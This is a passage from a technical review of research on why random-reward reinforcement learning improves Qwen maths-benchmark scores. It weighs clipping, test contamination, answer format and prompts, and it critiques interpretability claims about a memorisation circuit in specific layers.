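Experiments that directly changed the habit of writing Python give stronger evidence. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without further training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only models that are good at it. But when Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, while the incorrect-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Something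 other than code must therefore also be involved, and they suggest less repetition as one possible factor.

Further experiments removed the effect of clipping, either by switching it off in the code or by making only one update per batch so that it never applied. Without clipping, random rewards did not consistently improve scores. But training was also very unstable, and some runs reached high scores by chance. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

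Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. They derive bounds on how much it can contribute under random rewards and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. On their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, which isn't enough to make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, contrary to the pattern Shao and colleagues found, and cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

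### Contamination

Perhaps the model's pre-training data included the test questions. MATH-500 is public, and Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on a massive amount of web data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by cutting each question short and having models continue it.

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Although the rest of the question can't be deduced from these words, the model continued with the original question, about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

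On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reconstruction rate dropped to zero and its accuracy on incomplete problems dropped to 2.0%. A general ability to guess how maths questions end would have carried over to these newer problems.

This establishes that Qwen saw many of the questions, quite possibly with solutions. It doesn't establish that the gains from random rewards consist of remembered answers, so Wu and colleagues built a test that the model couldn't have seen. Their RandomCalculation generator strings together integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step example is

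$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.00037.$$

Exact answers like this are so rare that a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. The reward for correctness was therefore graded by the distance between the model's answer *a* and the true answer *b*:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

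with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. An answer of 8587 in the example would score about 0.5, since it is off by almost 1 in absolute terms but very close in relative terms.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and validated it on 300 others. With graded rewards for accuracy, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded when the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding inaccuracy made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

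Some of Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition whose problems Qwen can partly reconstruct. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the training data of every model they tested, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, each competition has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to a few questions.

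The weak point of the argument is that RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. It asks for long decimal arithmetic, while MATH-500 asks for short answers to worded problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues' own explanation, which also relies on clipping, strengthens this objection. Correct answers on MATH-500 typically have high probabilities in the original model, so clipping favours them, while tokens in ten-step RandomCalculation problems typically have probabilities around 0.5, where the average push is close to zero. If this explanation is right, random rewards should also help with new problems that the model finds easy. Isolating contamination would require new problems in the style of MATH-500 on which the model was as confident as it was on MATH-500 itself.

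They also measured how much the wording of responses overlapped before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both five-step and ten-step calculations, which they see as a sign of memory retrieval. But with correct rewards, the overlap on MATH-500 was 0.56, so the randomness of the rewards doesn't explain most of the difference between the datasets.

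### A stronger starting model

Chen and colleagues expect random rewards to be more likely to help a stronger model, because it has fewer wrong responses for training to reinforce by accident. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem and a coin flip decides whether each one is rewarded. If 4 responses are right, 6 of the 12 wrong ones will be rewarded on average, compared with only 2 wrong ones if 12 are right. This explanation doesn't depend on the model having seen the test.

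The flips get 8 of the 16 responses wrong for both models, because the stronger model also has more right responses that go unrewarded (6, compared with 2 for the weaker model). The argument therefore depends on how one measures the damage from each kind of error. It also seems better suited to explaining why a strong model is harmed less than to explaining why it improves.

This explanation predicts that random rewards should help strong models on problems they have never seen. The RandomCalculation results are evidence against that, at least for long arithmetic, but the gains Chen and colleagues report in other model families support the explanation.

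### Answer format

A model's score can rise because it starts writing answers where the scoring program looks for them. Lyu (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, New Box*. On one science question, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while a version trained with RLVR put "B" in an answer box. A program that reads only boxes would mark the first response wrong and the second right. On 500 such questions, training raised the score by 30.6 points when the program read only boxes, but by 9.8 points when it read answers in either place.

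Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from format. The figure was 77% when independent language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program. But these benchmarks were outside mathematics, and the training used correct rewards. On MATH-500, format produced almost no gain when programs read the boxed answers, because the original models already boxed nearly all the answers they gave. Misread answers are therefore unlikely to explain the 21.4-point gain.

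The prompt is a more plausible explanation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapper around a question, substantially lowers the scores of models that never trained on conversations, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The untrained model did so much better without the template that the apparent gains from training mostly made up for the template's harm. The irrelevant prompt from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also raised the score, by nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including that of Shao and colleagues. They argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a simple change of prompt.

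This is different from misreading an answer, because a better prompt changes what the model writes, often to something right. Random rewards may mostly teach the model to cope with a prompt that doesn't suit it. Nobody has shown that a new prompt and training correct the model's answers to the same questions, though this would be fairly easy to check.

### Random rewards as a test of ability

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random-reward training as a measurement tool. Ordinary probes learn from labelled answers, which raises Hewitt and Liang's worry that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Random rewards contain no labels, so Mao and colleagues argue that if a model still improves, the improvement is evidence about what it could already nearly do.

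They prove the point about labels formally. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step *t*, $C_t$ whether the response was correct, $X_t$ the prompt and $H_t$ everything that happened earlier in training. If each reward is an independent coin flip, then

$$I(R_t;\, C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0,$$

so knowing the reward gives no information about correctness. The proof imagines two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Since no step consults the key, the runs are identical. An answer key full of mistakes would produce exactly the same trained model.

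What the method measures is "reachability", the best average score that training can achieve from a given starting point:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, *B* is the training budget, $\mathcal{A}$ is any permitted training procedure, *U* is the randomness in a particular run, and *J* is now the score on the task. Random-reward training is one permitted procedure, so the best reachable score is at least as high as its average result.

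Mao and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. The tests were newly generated arithmetic word problems, and each run lasted 500 steps. They describe three stages:

- **Dormant.** After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards 0.5.
- **Receptive.** At the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3.
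- **Autodidactic.** Another 5 billion tokens later, in a phase of training on more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

The evidence for the last stage is weak. The average gain of 26.8 points comes mainly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve snapshots from the same phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Correct rewards also became useful before random ones in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, but the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never got past the receptive stage in the snapshots tested.

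Two further experiments test the rival explanations. In the first, Mao and colleagues took one snapshot of the model from the end of pre-training and another from 5 billion tokens later, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many wrong responses are rewarded. That number was the same for both snapshots, so their explanation predicts no difference between them.

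| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Starting score | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more both times, so the gain depends on the model as well as the training material. In the second row, one run produced most of the improvement. The sixteen runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the best run alone gained 66.5. The other fifteen averaged less than 0.4 points. The last row is better evidence, because no single run can account for its average. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' analysis of models that train on their own responses.

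The second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, a snapshot that started at 20.5% on real problems reached up to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Random tokens have no answer to remember, so these gains can't come from recalling training questions, but they could come from the answer format, which the instruction specifies.

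Results from the best runs can be misleading. Coin-flip rewards carry no information about correctness on average, but they can favour correct responses by luck in a particular run. Picking the best of 16 or 32 runs requires an answer key and tends to select these lucky runs. Mao and colleagues' formal definition uses the average gain, which avoids this problem.

Training on meaningless rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, because the rewards carry no information about that. But the training still changes the model and may assemble a skill from parts that weren't working together before, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. Mao and colleagues say the model may just learn to generate its answers more reliably, and they suggest checking how often the original model gets each problem right over many samples. If it already solved most of them occasionally,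 training mainly made it more consistent. The model has to work out the answers to newly generated problems, so beforehand it had at most the ability to solve them, not the answers themselves. Being able to reach an answer after 500 steps of further training is also a weaker property than being able to produce it under some ordinary prompt.

### Was the answer there beforehand?

The explanations make different predictions about a question that a model gets wrong before random-reward training and right afterwards.

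| Explanation | Did the model hold this answer beforehand? | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and code | Not necessarily, but it had a method that would find it | Forcing the method works without training |
| Contamination | Yes, from pre-training | Part of the question brings out the answer, and new questions show no gain |
| Model strength | Not necessarily | Gains follow starting accuracy, on new questions too |
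| Format or prompt | It could already give the answer, but the test missed it or the prompt got in the way | Re-scoring or a new prompt removes the gain |
| Reachable ability | No, it works the answer out | New questions show gains if the prompt names the task |

These explanations can all be true. Qwen may have memorised solutions written in Python, and either clipping or a better prompt could make it output them more often. The evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated is very strong, but how much of the 21.4-point gain this explains is unknown. Gains on newly generated problems suggest that contamination can't explain every improvement under random rewards.

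Yan and colleagues build on the contamination account. They treat questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and use these "leakage samples" to look for a memory-retrieval circuit. But every explanation in the table would produce such questions, and so would lucky sampling, as on question 42. Yan and colleagues also test whether the model can complete partial questions, which is a more direct test of leakage. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that smaller gains on LiveMathBench come from format or dormant ability instead of memory.

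## Which layers retrieve the answer in the trained Qwen model?

Yan and colleagues locate the retrieval in layers 18 to 20 of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on spurious rewards. They argue that these layers, which they call the Functional Anchor, trigger recall of a memorised answer. In their account, the layers from 21 on, called the Structural Adapters, then transform that signal into a form the model can output. The two groups of layers make up the Anchor-Adapter circuit. A circuit is a set of components that jointly produce some behaviour.

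The account is appealing mainly because several of Yan and colleagues' measurements point to roughly the same layers. But many of them compare two groups of questions, and the way the researchers formed those groups could produce some of the differences they found.

### Leakage and stable questions

The experiments compare the original model with a trained checkpoint from *Spurious Rewards*. Yan and colleagues tested both on six benchmarks and studied three more closely: MATH-500 and MinervaMath, which showed the largest changes, and LiveMathBench, a control whose questions the model is unlikely to have seen. Leakage samples are questions that only the trained model got right. Stable samples are questions that both models got right, and Yan and colleagues treat them as examples of reasoning.

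That last step is doubtful. A model that has memorised an answer very well will give it both before and after training, so the best-memorised questions should end up in the stable group.

The leakage group has a bigger problem. Yan and colleagues picked these questions because the original model got them wrong, but the MATH-500 benchmark scores came from one attempt per question. When they ran the original model on the leakage questions again for a later experiment, it got 78% right.

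Bad luck explains part of this. A model that solves a question 78% of the time still fails on about one attempt in five, and one failure before training followed by one success afterwards is enough to make a leakage sample. But luck alone would struggle to produce a figure that high. Let *p* be the original model's chance of solving a question and *q* the trained model's. If nothing else changes between runs, the original model's expected score on a second attempt at the leakage questions is

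$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)q]}{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)q]} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]}{\mathbb{E}[q]},$$

where the averages cover the whole benchmark. The inequality holds because questions with a high *p* are less likely to enter the group. With the scores in *Spurious Rewards*, 49.4% before training and 73.5% after training on incorrect answers, the limit is about 67%. A small sample could still reach 78% by chance, but a difference in the prompt or sampling settings would explain it more easily. Either way, the original model could already answer most of these questions.

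### Completing questions and answers

Yan and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' test, which uses incomplete questions. After spurious training, the model reproduced the original wording of MATH-500's leakage questions more closely and answered them correctly more often. Neither measure improved on LiveMathBench's leakage questions.

Some of the rise in correct answers comes from selection, because the group includes only questions the trained model got right. But the LiveMathBench questions were selected the same way and showed no improvement, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Training seems to have made the model better at completing text it had seen before. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did badly on this test with or without training.

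LiveMathBench scores rose a little on complete questions, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to format or dormant ability because of this consistency, but recall of memorised answers would also improve the same questions whatever the reward.

Their next measurement is perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises a model. For an answer *Y* of *T* tokens that follows a prompt *X*,

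$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A one-token answer with a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. If its probability rises to 50%, the perplexity falls to 2.

Yan and colleagues tracked perplexity through 150 steps of training that rewarded incorrect answers. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose, which they call the Perplexity Paradox. They think the model lost some of its general ability to predict text as it formed a direct route from question to memorised answer. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo, and both stayed high in Qwen on LiveMathBench.

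The fall is the more interesting change because the correct answers became more likely even though the rewards went to wrong answers. The model therefore can't have learned the correct answers from the rewards.

The rise isn't very paradoxical. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of tokens in the model's responses and does nothing to keep the model's predictions of the question text fixed, so some drift is to be expected. Llama and OLMo drifted too.

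Answer perplexity could also fall without any recall. Many MATH-500 answers are short whole numbers, so if training makes the model more likely to write a bare number after a question, the perplexity of "2" will fall on any question with that answer. Measuring the perplexity of a wrong answer of the same kind would help test for this. If "3" also becomes more likely on those questions, the model has mostly learned the format of the answers.

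### Copying activations between models

Yan and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers that retrieve the answer. They call it path patching, a name that usually refers to patching the connection between two particular components. They describe the procedure differently in two passages. In one, they swap activations between leakage and stable questions. In the other, they copy activations from the trained model into the original model at particular layers and measure how much accuracy recovers.

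Swapping between questions would show how the model processes the two groups differently, while copying between models would show what training changed. The published curves show recovered accuracy, which fits copying between models better. The code that Yan and colleagues released should show which procedure produced the curves.

Patching MLP blocks recovered more accuracy than patching attention heads, so the paper concludes that the MLPs store the answers. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. The paper places the Anchor in layers 18–20, just before the drop.

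This is weak evidence for a trigger in layers 18 to 20, because patching much earlier layers also gave high recovery. An early MLP block can hardly pass on an answer that the model hasn't retrieved yet. The early patches may have done very little. The original model gets 78% of the MATH-500 leakage questions right without a patch, so if "recovery" means accuracy on those questions, a patch with no effect would appear to recover 78%. The plateau would then show that early patches are harmless, and the drop would show that later patches lower accuracy.

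Yan and colleagues instead argue that the drop occurs because, from layer 21, the trained model represents information in a form that the original model's remaining layers can't use. But this mismatch should matter less as fewer layers remain, and copying the entire residual stream after the last layer would reproduce the trained model's output exactly. Patching a single MLP block may not follow this pattern, since the rest of the stream still comes from the original model.

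In Llama, recovery was very low at every layer. Yan and colleagues take this as confirmation that Llama lacks the circuit, but spurious training had barely improved Llama, so patching had little gain to recover.

### Which parts of the MLP matter

Yan and colleagues also damaged one matrix at a time in each MLP block and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

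$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap.

They replaced every entry in $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ with the average of its matrix, so each matrix gives every neuron in the block the same value. They replaced $W_{\text{down}}$ with random numbers of the same overall size, so the block still writes to the stream, but in random directions.

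In Qwen, the divergence for $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ peaked at layers 21 and 22 and then declined, while the divergence for $W_{\text{down}}$ kept rising to a high plateau. In Llama and OLMo, the divergence for all three matrices rose steadily with depth.

Damaging a matrix shows how much the model depends on it, but a model can depend heavily on weights that training barely changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that spurious training changed the weights most at the peak, which Yan and colleagues call the "locus of maximal parametric change". Measuring the change would require comparing the trained weights with the original ones. Running the same test on the original model would at least show whether the peak was already there.

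Layer 23 may well have been important before RLVR. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from four versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, a version trained on a stronger model's outputs, and a version trained with RLVR. In all four, removing layer 23 severely damaged performance on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while removing nearby layers did less damage. Across Qwen and Llama, removing the critical layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%, and later training hardly changed the pattern.

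Nepal and colleagues also clustered the model's token representations at each layer and compared the clusters with those at the first layer. For Qwen, the similarity fell sharply between layers 20 and 25. They present this analysis as exploratory and studied the general-purpose model instead of the maths version. Still, Qwen2.5-7B seems to have a stretch of layers that is unusually important for maths regardless of later training, and Yan and colleagues' divergence peak falls inside it.

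### Two solutions to question 42

The logit lens provides the most direct evidence of a correct answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one. Question 42 of MATH-500 gives the inequality −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8, whose solution has the form *a* < *x* < *b*, and asks for *a* + *b*, which is 4. Yan and colleagues traced their two sampled solutions, one ending in 4 and the other in 3.

In the successful run, the MLP block at layer 19 gives "4" some early support, which dips at layers 21 and 22. The block at layer 23 then strongly promotes "4", which stays ahead until the output. In the failed run, which outputs "3", the blocks in layers 23 to 25 still promote "4", and Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the weaker early signal at layer 19. They conclude that the later MLPs store the memorised answer. They report the same rise, dip and second rise on two other questions.

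The transcripts suggest another explanation. In the failed run, the model writes a short program that halves both bounds to get −2 and 4, then adds 1 to the lower bound but mistakenly leaves the upper bound unchanged. The program therefore adds −1 and 4, and the model correctly gives its output as 3. MLP blocks that promote "4" near the end could be responding to the unfinished upper bound in this working rather than to a memorised answer.

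The error also occurs long before the final digit. Once the model has written a program that evaluates to 3, a weaker signal for "4" at layer 19 could be a result of the mistake instead of its cause. The successful run is hard to interpret too, because by the end the model has already written "−1 + 5 = 4" and a program output of 4, and only has to copy the answer.

A modified question could help separate these explanations. The solution to −6 < 2(*x* − 1) < 10 also has *a* + *b* = 4, and the same mistake would again give 3, but the unfinished upper bound would be 5. If the late MLPs promoted "5" in a failed run, they would be promoting the intermediate value. If they promoted "4", they would probably be computing the right answer, since the model is unlikely to have memorised the new question. If they promoted neither, recall would seem a more likely source of the "4" in the original run.

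Nepal and colleagues also ran the same ablations on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and found no critical layer. The largest drops were only 10 to 30%. This complicates the idea that layer 23 supplies memorised answers, since removing a layer that mainly retrieved them should hurt factual recall badly. However, the maths and trivia drops aren't strictly comparable, because a damaged model has hundreds of tokens in which to make a mistake in a maths solution and only a few in a trivia answer.

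### Late answers in Llama and OLMo

Yan and colleagues made the same traces for Llama and OLMo. In both models, the answer token's probability stays near zero through most of the network and rises only in the last few layers, whether the output is right or wrong. They see the lack of an earlier peak as evidence that neither model has a Functional Anchor.

This also means that an answer emerging in late layers is not evidence that it is correct or memorised. The late "2" in the amplified run on question 213 looks more like the traces from Llama and OLMo than like the successful trace on question 42.

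The logit lens works better on some model families than others, so an answer might also be present in Llama's middle layers in a form the lens can't decode.

The control models may not be reasoning soundly either. In one of the printed solutions, OLMo has to find the minimum of (*x* + *y*)(*y* + *z*) for positive numbers that satisfy *xyz*(*x* + *y* + *z*) = 1. It tries *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0, writes that these values don't satisfy the constraint, and uses them anyway to conclude that the minimum is 2. The answer is right, but the argument doesn't establish it, so the model could have guessed or partly memorized it.

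Mao and colleagues found that random rewards improved performance on new problems in OLMo-2-7B as well. So if OLMo has no Anchor, spurious training can sometimes work without one.

### Where the two groups of questions separate

Yan and colleagues then treated the residual stream as a point that moves continuously through the network. They trained a small neural network $f$ to approximate the change from each layer to the next, as a differential equation:

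$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h, t).$$

With this model, they compared the paths of leakage and stable questions. What they call the separation force is the size of the difference between the two groups' movements:

$$\left\lVert \frac{dh_{\text{leak}}}{dt} - \frac{dh_{\text{stable}}}{dt} \right\rVert.$$

The separation force peaked at layers 18 to 20. The researchers also calculated a velocity difference, which compares only how far each group moves. If one group moves 1 unit north and the other moves 1 unit east, the separation force is about 1.4 and the velocity difference is 0. The velocity difference was smallest at layer 19 and grew in later layers. They infer that layers 18 to 20 set the direction and later layers amplify it.

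As separate evidence, they trained linear probes to distinguish leakage questions from stable ones. These worked best at layer 20.

Yan and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the equation "mathematically confirms" the role of these layers. They fitted the equation to steps between layers that they could have compared directly, so it is mostly a smoothed version of the same data. The "force" is a difference between two groups of activations, and the analysis does not test whether that difference affects the answer.

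The groups also differ in more than memorisation, since the model solved the stable questions both times and they are probably easier on average. If Qwen starts to process easy and hard questions differently around layers 18 to 20, the equation and the probes would give the same results. Repeating the comparison on the original model would help, because if the paths already separated at those layers before training, spurious rewards didn't create the split.

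### Restoring the original weights

The most informative experiments change the model's weights. Yan and colleagues took the trained model and put back the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 (the Anchor reset) or layers 21 and 22 (the Adapter reset). They then tested the mixed models on the leakage questions:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Adapter reset | 92% | 78% |
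| Anchor reset | 86% | 72% |
| Original | 78% | 50% |

The Anchor reset removed 12 of the 20 points between the trained and original models on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 points on MinervaMath. If the improvement were spread evenly over all 28 layers and the effects added up, resetting three layers should remove only about 2 points on MATH-500 and 4 on MinervaMath. These results are the best evidence that the layers Yan and colleagues identified matter more than most.

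The evidence that the Anchor matters more than the Adapter is much weaker. The Anchor reset changes three layers, while the Adapter reset changes only two. Per layer, the Anchor reset lowers the score by 4 points on MATH-500 and about 5.3 on MinervaMath, compared with 3 and 5 for the Adapter reset. The samples also seem small. Every percentage in the table is even, which would fit 50 questions per benchmark. If so, the two resets differ by three questions on each benchmark.

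Yan and colleagues also tested whether the circuit is sufficient by keeping the trained MLP weights only in chosen layers and restoring the original weights in the rest. On MinervaMath, a model that kept trained weights in layers 18 to 22 scored 46%, slightly below the original model's 50%. They say that neither group of layers is sufficient alone and that the two work together. But this model had both groups and still did not improve on the original, so the improvement must also depend on the rest of the network.

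Keeping trained weights only in layers 21 and 22 gave an even worse result, 32%. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the Adapter depends on a signal from the Anchor. But that dependence wouldn't explain why the mixed model did so much worse than the original, which also has no trained Anchor. The simplest explanation is that combining layers from two versions of a model itself does damage. If so, part of the loss from the Anchor reset may also come from mismatched weights. Resetting three other layers, such as 10 to 12, would give a rough estimate of this effect.

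*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes another complication with layer swaps. The researchers trained models to ignore misleading cues in a prompt, then swapped blocks of the trained attention weights into the original model. They note that the effects of separate blocks can't be added together, because two blocks can each reproduce most of the same improvement. They also checked individual items, since a model with swapped blocks and the trained model can fix different ones. Comparing total scores, as in the table above, would miss this.

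Calling the Anchor the main store of memorised answers also has a conceptual problem. If Qwen memorised the answers during pre-training, they must be in the original weights, so restoring those weights can't delete them. A reset can only remove what spurious training added, such as a better way of triggering recall.

Randomising the Anchor's weights does delete what the original model stored there, and it lowered the score on the MATH-500 leakage questions from 78% to 34%. But it also destroys everything else those layers do and adds noise to the input of every later layer. Qwen does badly at maths after losing a single layer near the same depth, so a large drop could occur even if the Anchor held no memorised answers.

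The resets barely affected stable questions on MATH-500 and MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues put weight on this result, but it was close to guaranteed, because both the original and the trained model answer these questions correctly and a mixture of the two probably will too. The leakage questions are the ones on which the two models differed, so moving the trained model back towards the original should lower its score on them whichever layers are reset.

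On LiveMathBench the pattern was reversed. The leakage questions stayed at about 70% across conditions, while the stable ones were more sensitive. Yan and colleagues attribute this to other differences between the two groups of questions. That is plausible, but such differences could also affect the results on MATH-500 and MinervaMath.

### Smaller and newer Qwen models

Yan and colleagues also report a replication on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 38 leakage cases. Each case accounts for 2.6 percentage points, so a difference as small as the one between the Anchor and Adapter resets on MATH-500 would amount to two or three cases.

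Yan and colleagues found mixed results for the newer Qwen3-8B. It completed partial questions better as it saw more of each prompt, but spurious training made less difference than it had in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Patching didn't produce the pattern they had used to locate the Anchor. The recovery curve looked more like those of Llama and OLMo, and they attribute this similarity to weaker contamination.

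The MLP test did produce a peak in Qwen3-8B, but at layer 33. *JetSpec++* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, reports that the model has 36 layers, counted from 0, so layer 33 is third from the end. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five or six layers follow the peak. Yan and colleagues consider the two peaks evidence of a mechanism common to Qwen models. If so, its position varies considerably, and the layer numbers 18 to 20 don't carry over from one model to the other.

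In a successful Qwen3-8B solution, the lens showed the familiar rise, dip and rise. In a failed one, it showed several smaller peaks, which Yan and colleagues interpret as unsuccessful retrieval. A factoring error explains the printed example of a failure more simply. The problem is to find the smallest positive *a* for which all roots of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ are real, and the answer is 3. The model correctly derives the condition $4a^2 - 12a \ge 0$ for its chosen method, but factors the left side as $4a(a-1)$ instead of $4a(a-3)$, so it answers 1. With the correct factor, the same working would have led it to 3.

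## What happened when the retrieval neurons were amplified?

Yan and colleagues also tried a much finer intervention than restoring the original weights in three layers, which changes hundreds of millions of numbers at once. They left every weight unchanged and multiplied the activations of ten neurons in one layer while the model wrote its solution. In the most sensitive layer, this changed accuracy on the leakage questions by about 4 percentage points. They report that it turned a wrong answer to question 213 into the right one.

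The ten neurons were chosen partly using the correct answer, so amplifying them could have added the answer to the computation instead of revealing that it was already there.

### Picking ten neurons out of 18,944

To score a neuron, Yan and colleagues work out which tokens its value vector favours. They decode the vector with the logit lens and list the ten tokens with the highest logits. The neuron's score is

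$$s_i = |k_i|\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{|\text{Top-10}(w_i) \cap \text{Tokens}(y)|}{|\text{Tokens}(y)|}\right),$$

where $k_i$ is the neuron's key, *y* is the correct answer, and λ sets how much a match with the answer counts. The ten neurons with the highest scores in a layer become the targets.

For a single-token answer such as "2", the fraction is 1 if the token is on the neuron's list and 0 if it isn't. If λ is 1, a neuron with a key of 3 that favours "2" scores 6, more than a neuron with a key of 5 that favours other tokens.

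The score does not depend on the sign of the key. A neuron with a key of −3 and "2" on its list also scores 6, although tripling its key would make "2" less likely. Nor does the score depend on the length of the value vector, which the lens's normalisation removes, so a very active neuron that writes almost nothing to the stream can rank near the top. Direct logit attribution would have avoided both problems because it accounts for sign and length.

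Most of the ten neurons may have nothing to do with the answer. Using the MLP width from the *Reviser* configuration, the top-ten lists in one layer have 189,440 places in total. The vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, so the average token appears on about 1.25 lists per layer. Digits may well appear on more. But if "2" were a typical token, eight or nine of the ten neurons would have been chosen only because they were very active, and the name "retrieval neurons" would overstate their role.

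To check their selection, Yan and colleagues plotted the chosen neurons' average activation in each layer. It was highest in layers 19, 21 and 24, which they take as confirmation that these neurons are central to the memorisation circuit. But they had selected the neurons for being active, so high activation was guaranteed. The differences between layers could reflect how large activations generally are in each layer, and plotting the average for all neurons would show whether they do. Only one of the three layers is in the proposed Anchor.

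### What the scaling does

The intervention replaces each chosen key $k_i$ with $\alpha k_i$, which changes the output of the MLP block by

$$\Delta = (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} k_i\, w_i.$$

At α = 1, the ten neurons' contribution to the block is unchanged. At α = 0.2 it falls by 80%, and at α = 3 it rises by 200%. Amplifying the neurons at α = 3 therefore changes their contribution two and a half times as much as suppressing them at α = 0.2, and twice as much as switching them off. If amplification changes an answer and suppression doesn't, this larger change may be the reason.

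Researchers could check whether the tripled keys are realistic by comparing them with the same neurons' keys in the model trained on spurious rewards. Amplification would be a fair imitation of training if training had raised those keys by a similar amount on question 213. If training had barely changed them, the amplified model would be doing something that neither the original nor the trained model does.

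### Effects across the leakage questions

Layer 18 was the most sensitive to scaling. Suppressing its chosen neurons lowered accuracy on the leakage questions by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Yan and colleagues see this as consistent with the layer's role in the Functional Anchor. Scaling the neurons had no systematic effect on a leakage-free dataset, so they conclude that the intervention targets contamination without affecting general reasoning.

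The effect is small compared with the gap between the original and trained models that it is meant to explain. That gap was 20 points on the MATH-500 leakage questions and 38 points on those from MinervaMath.

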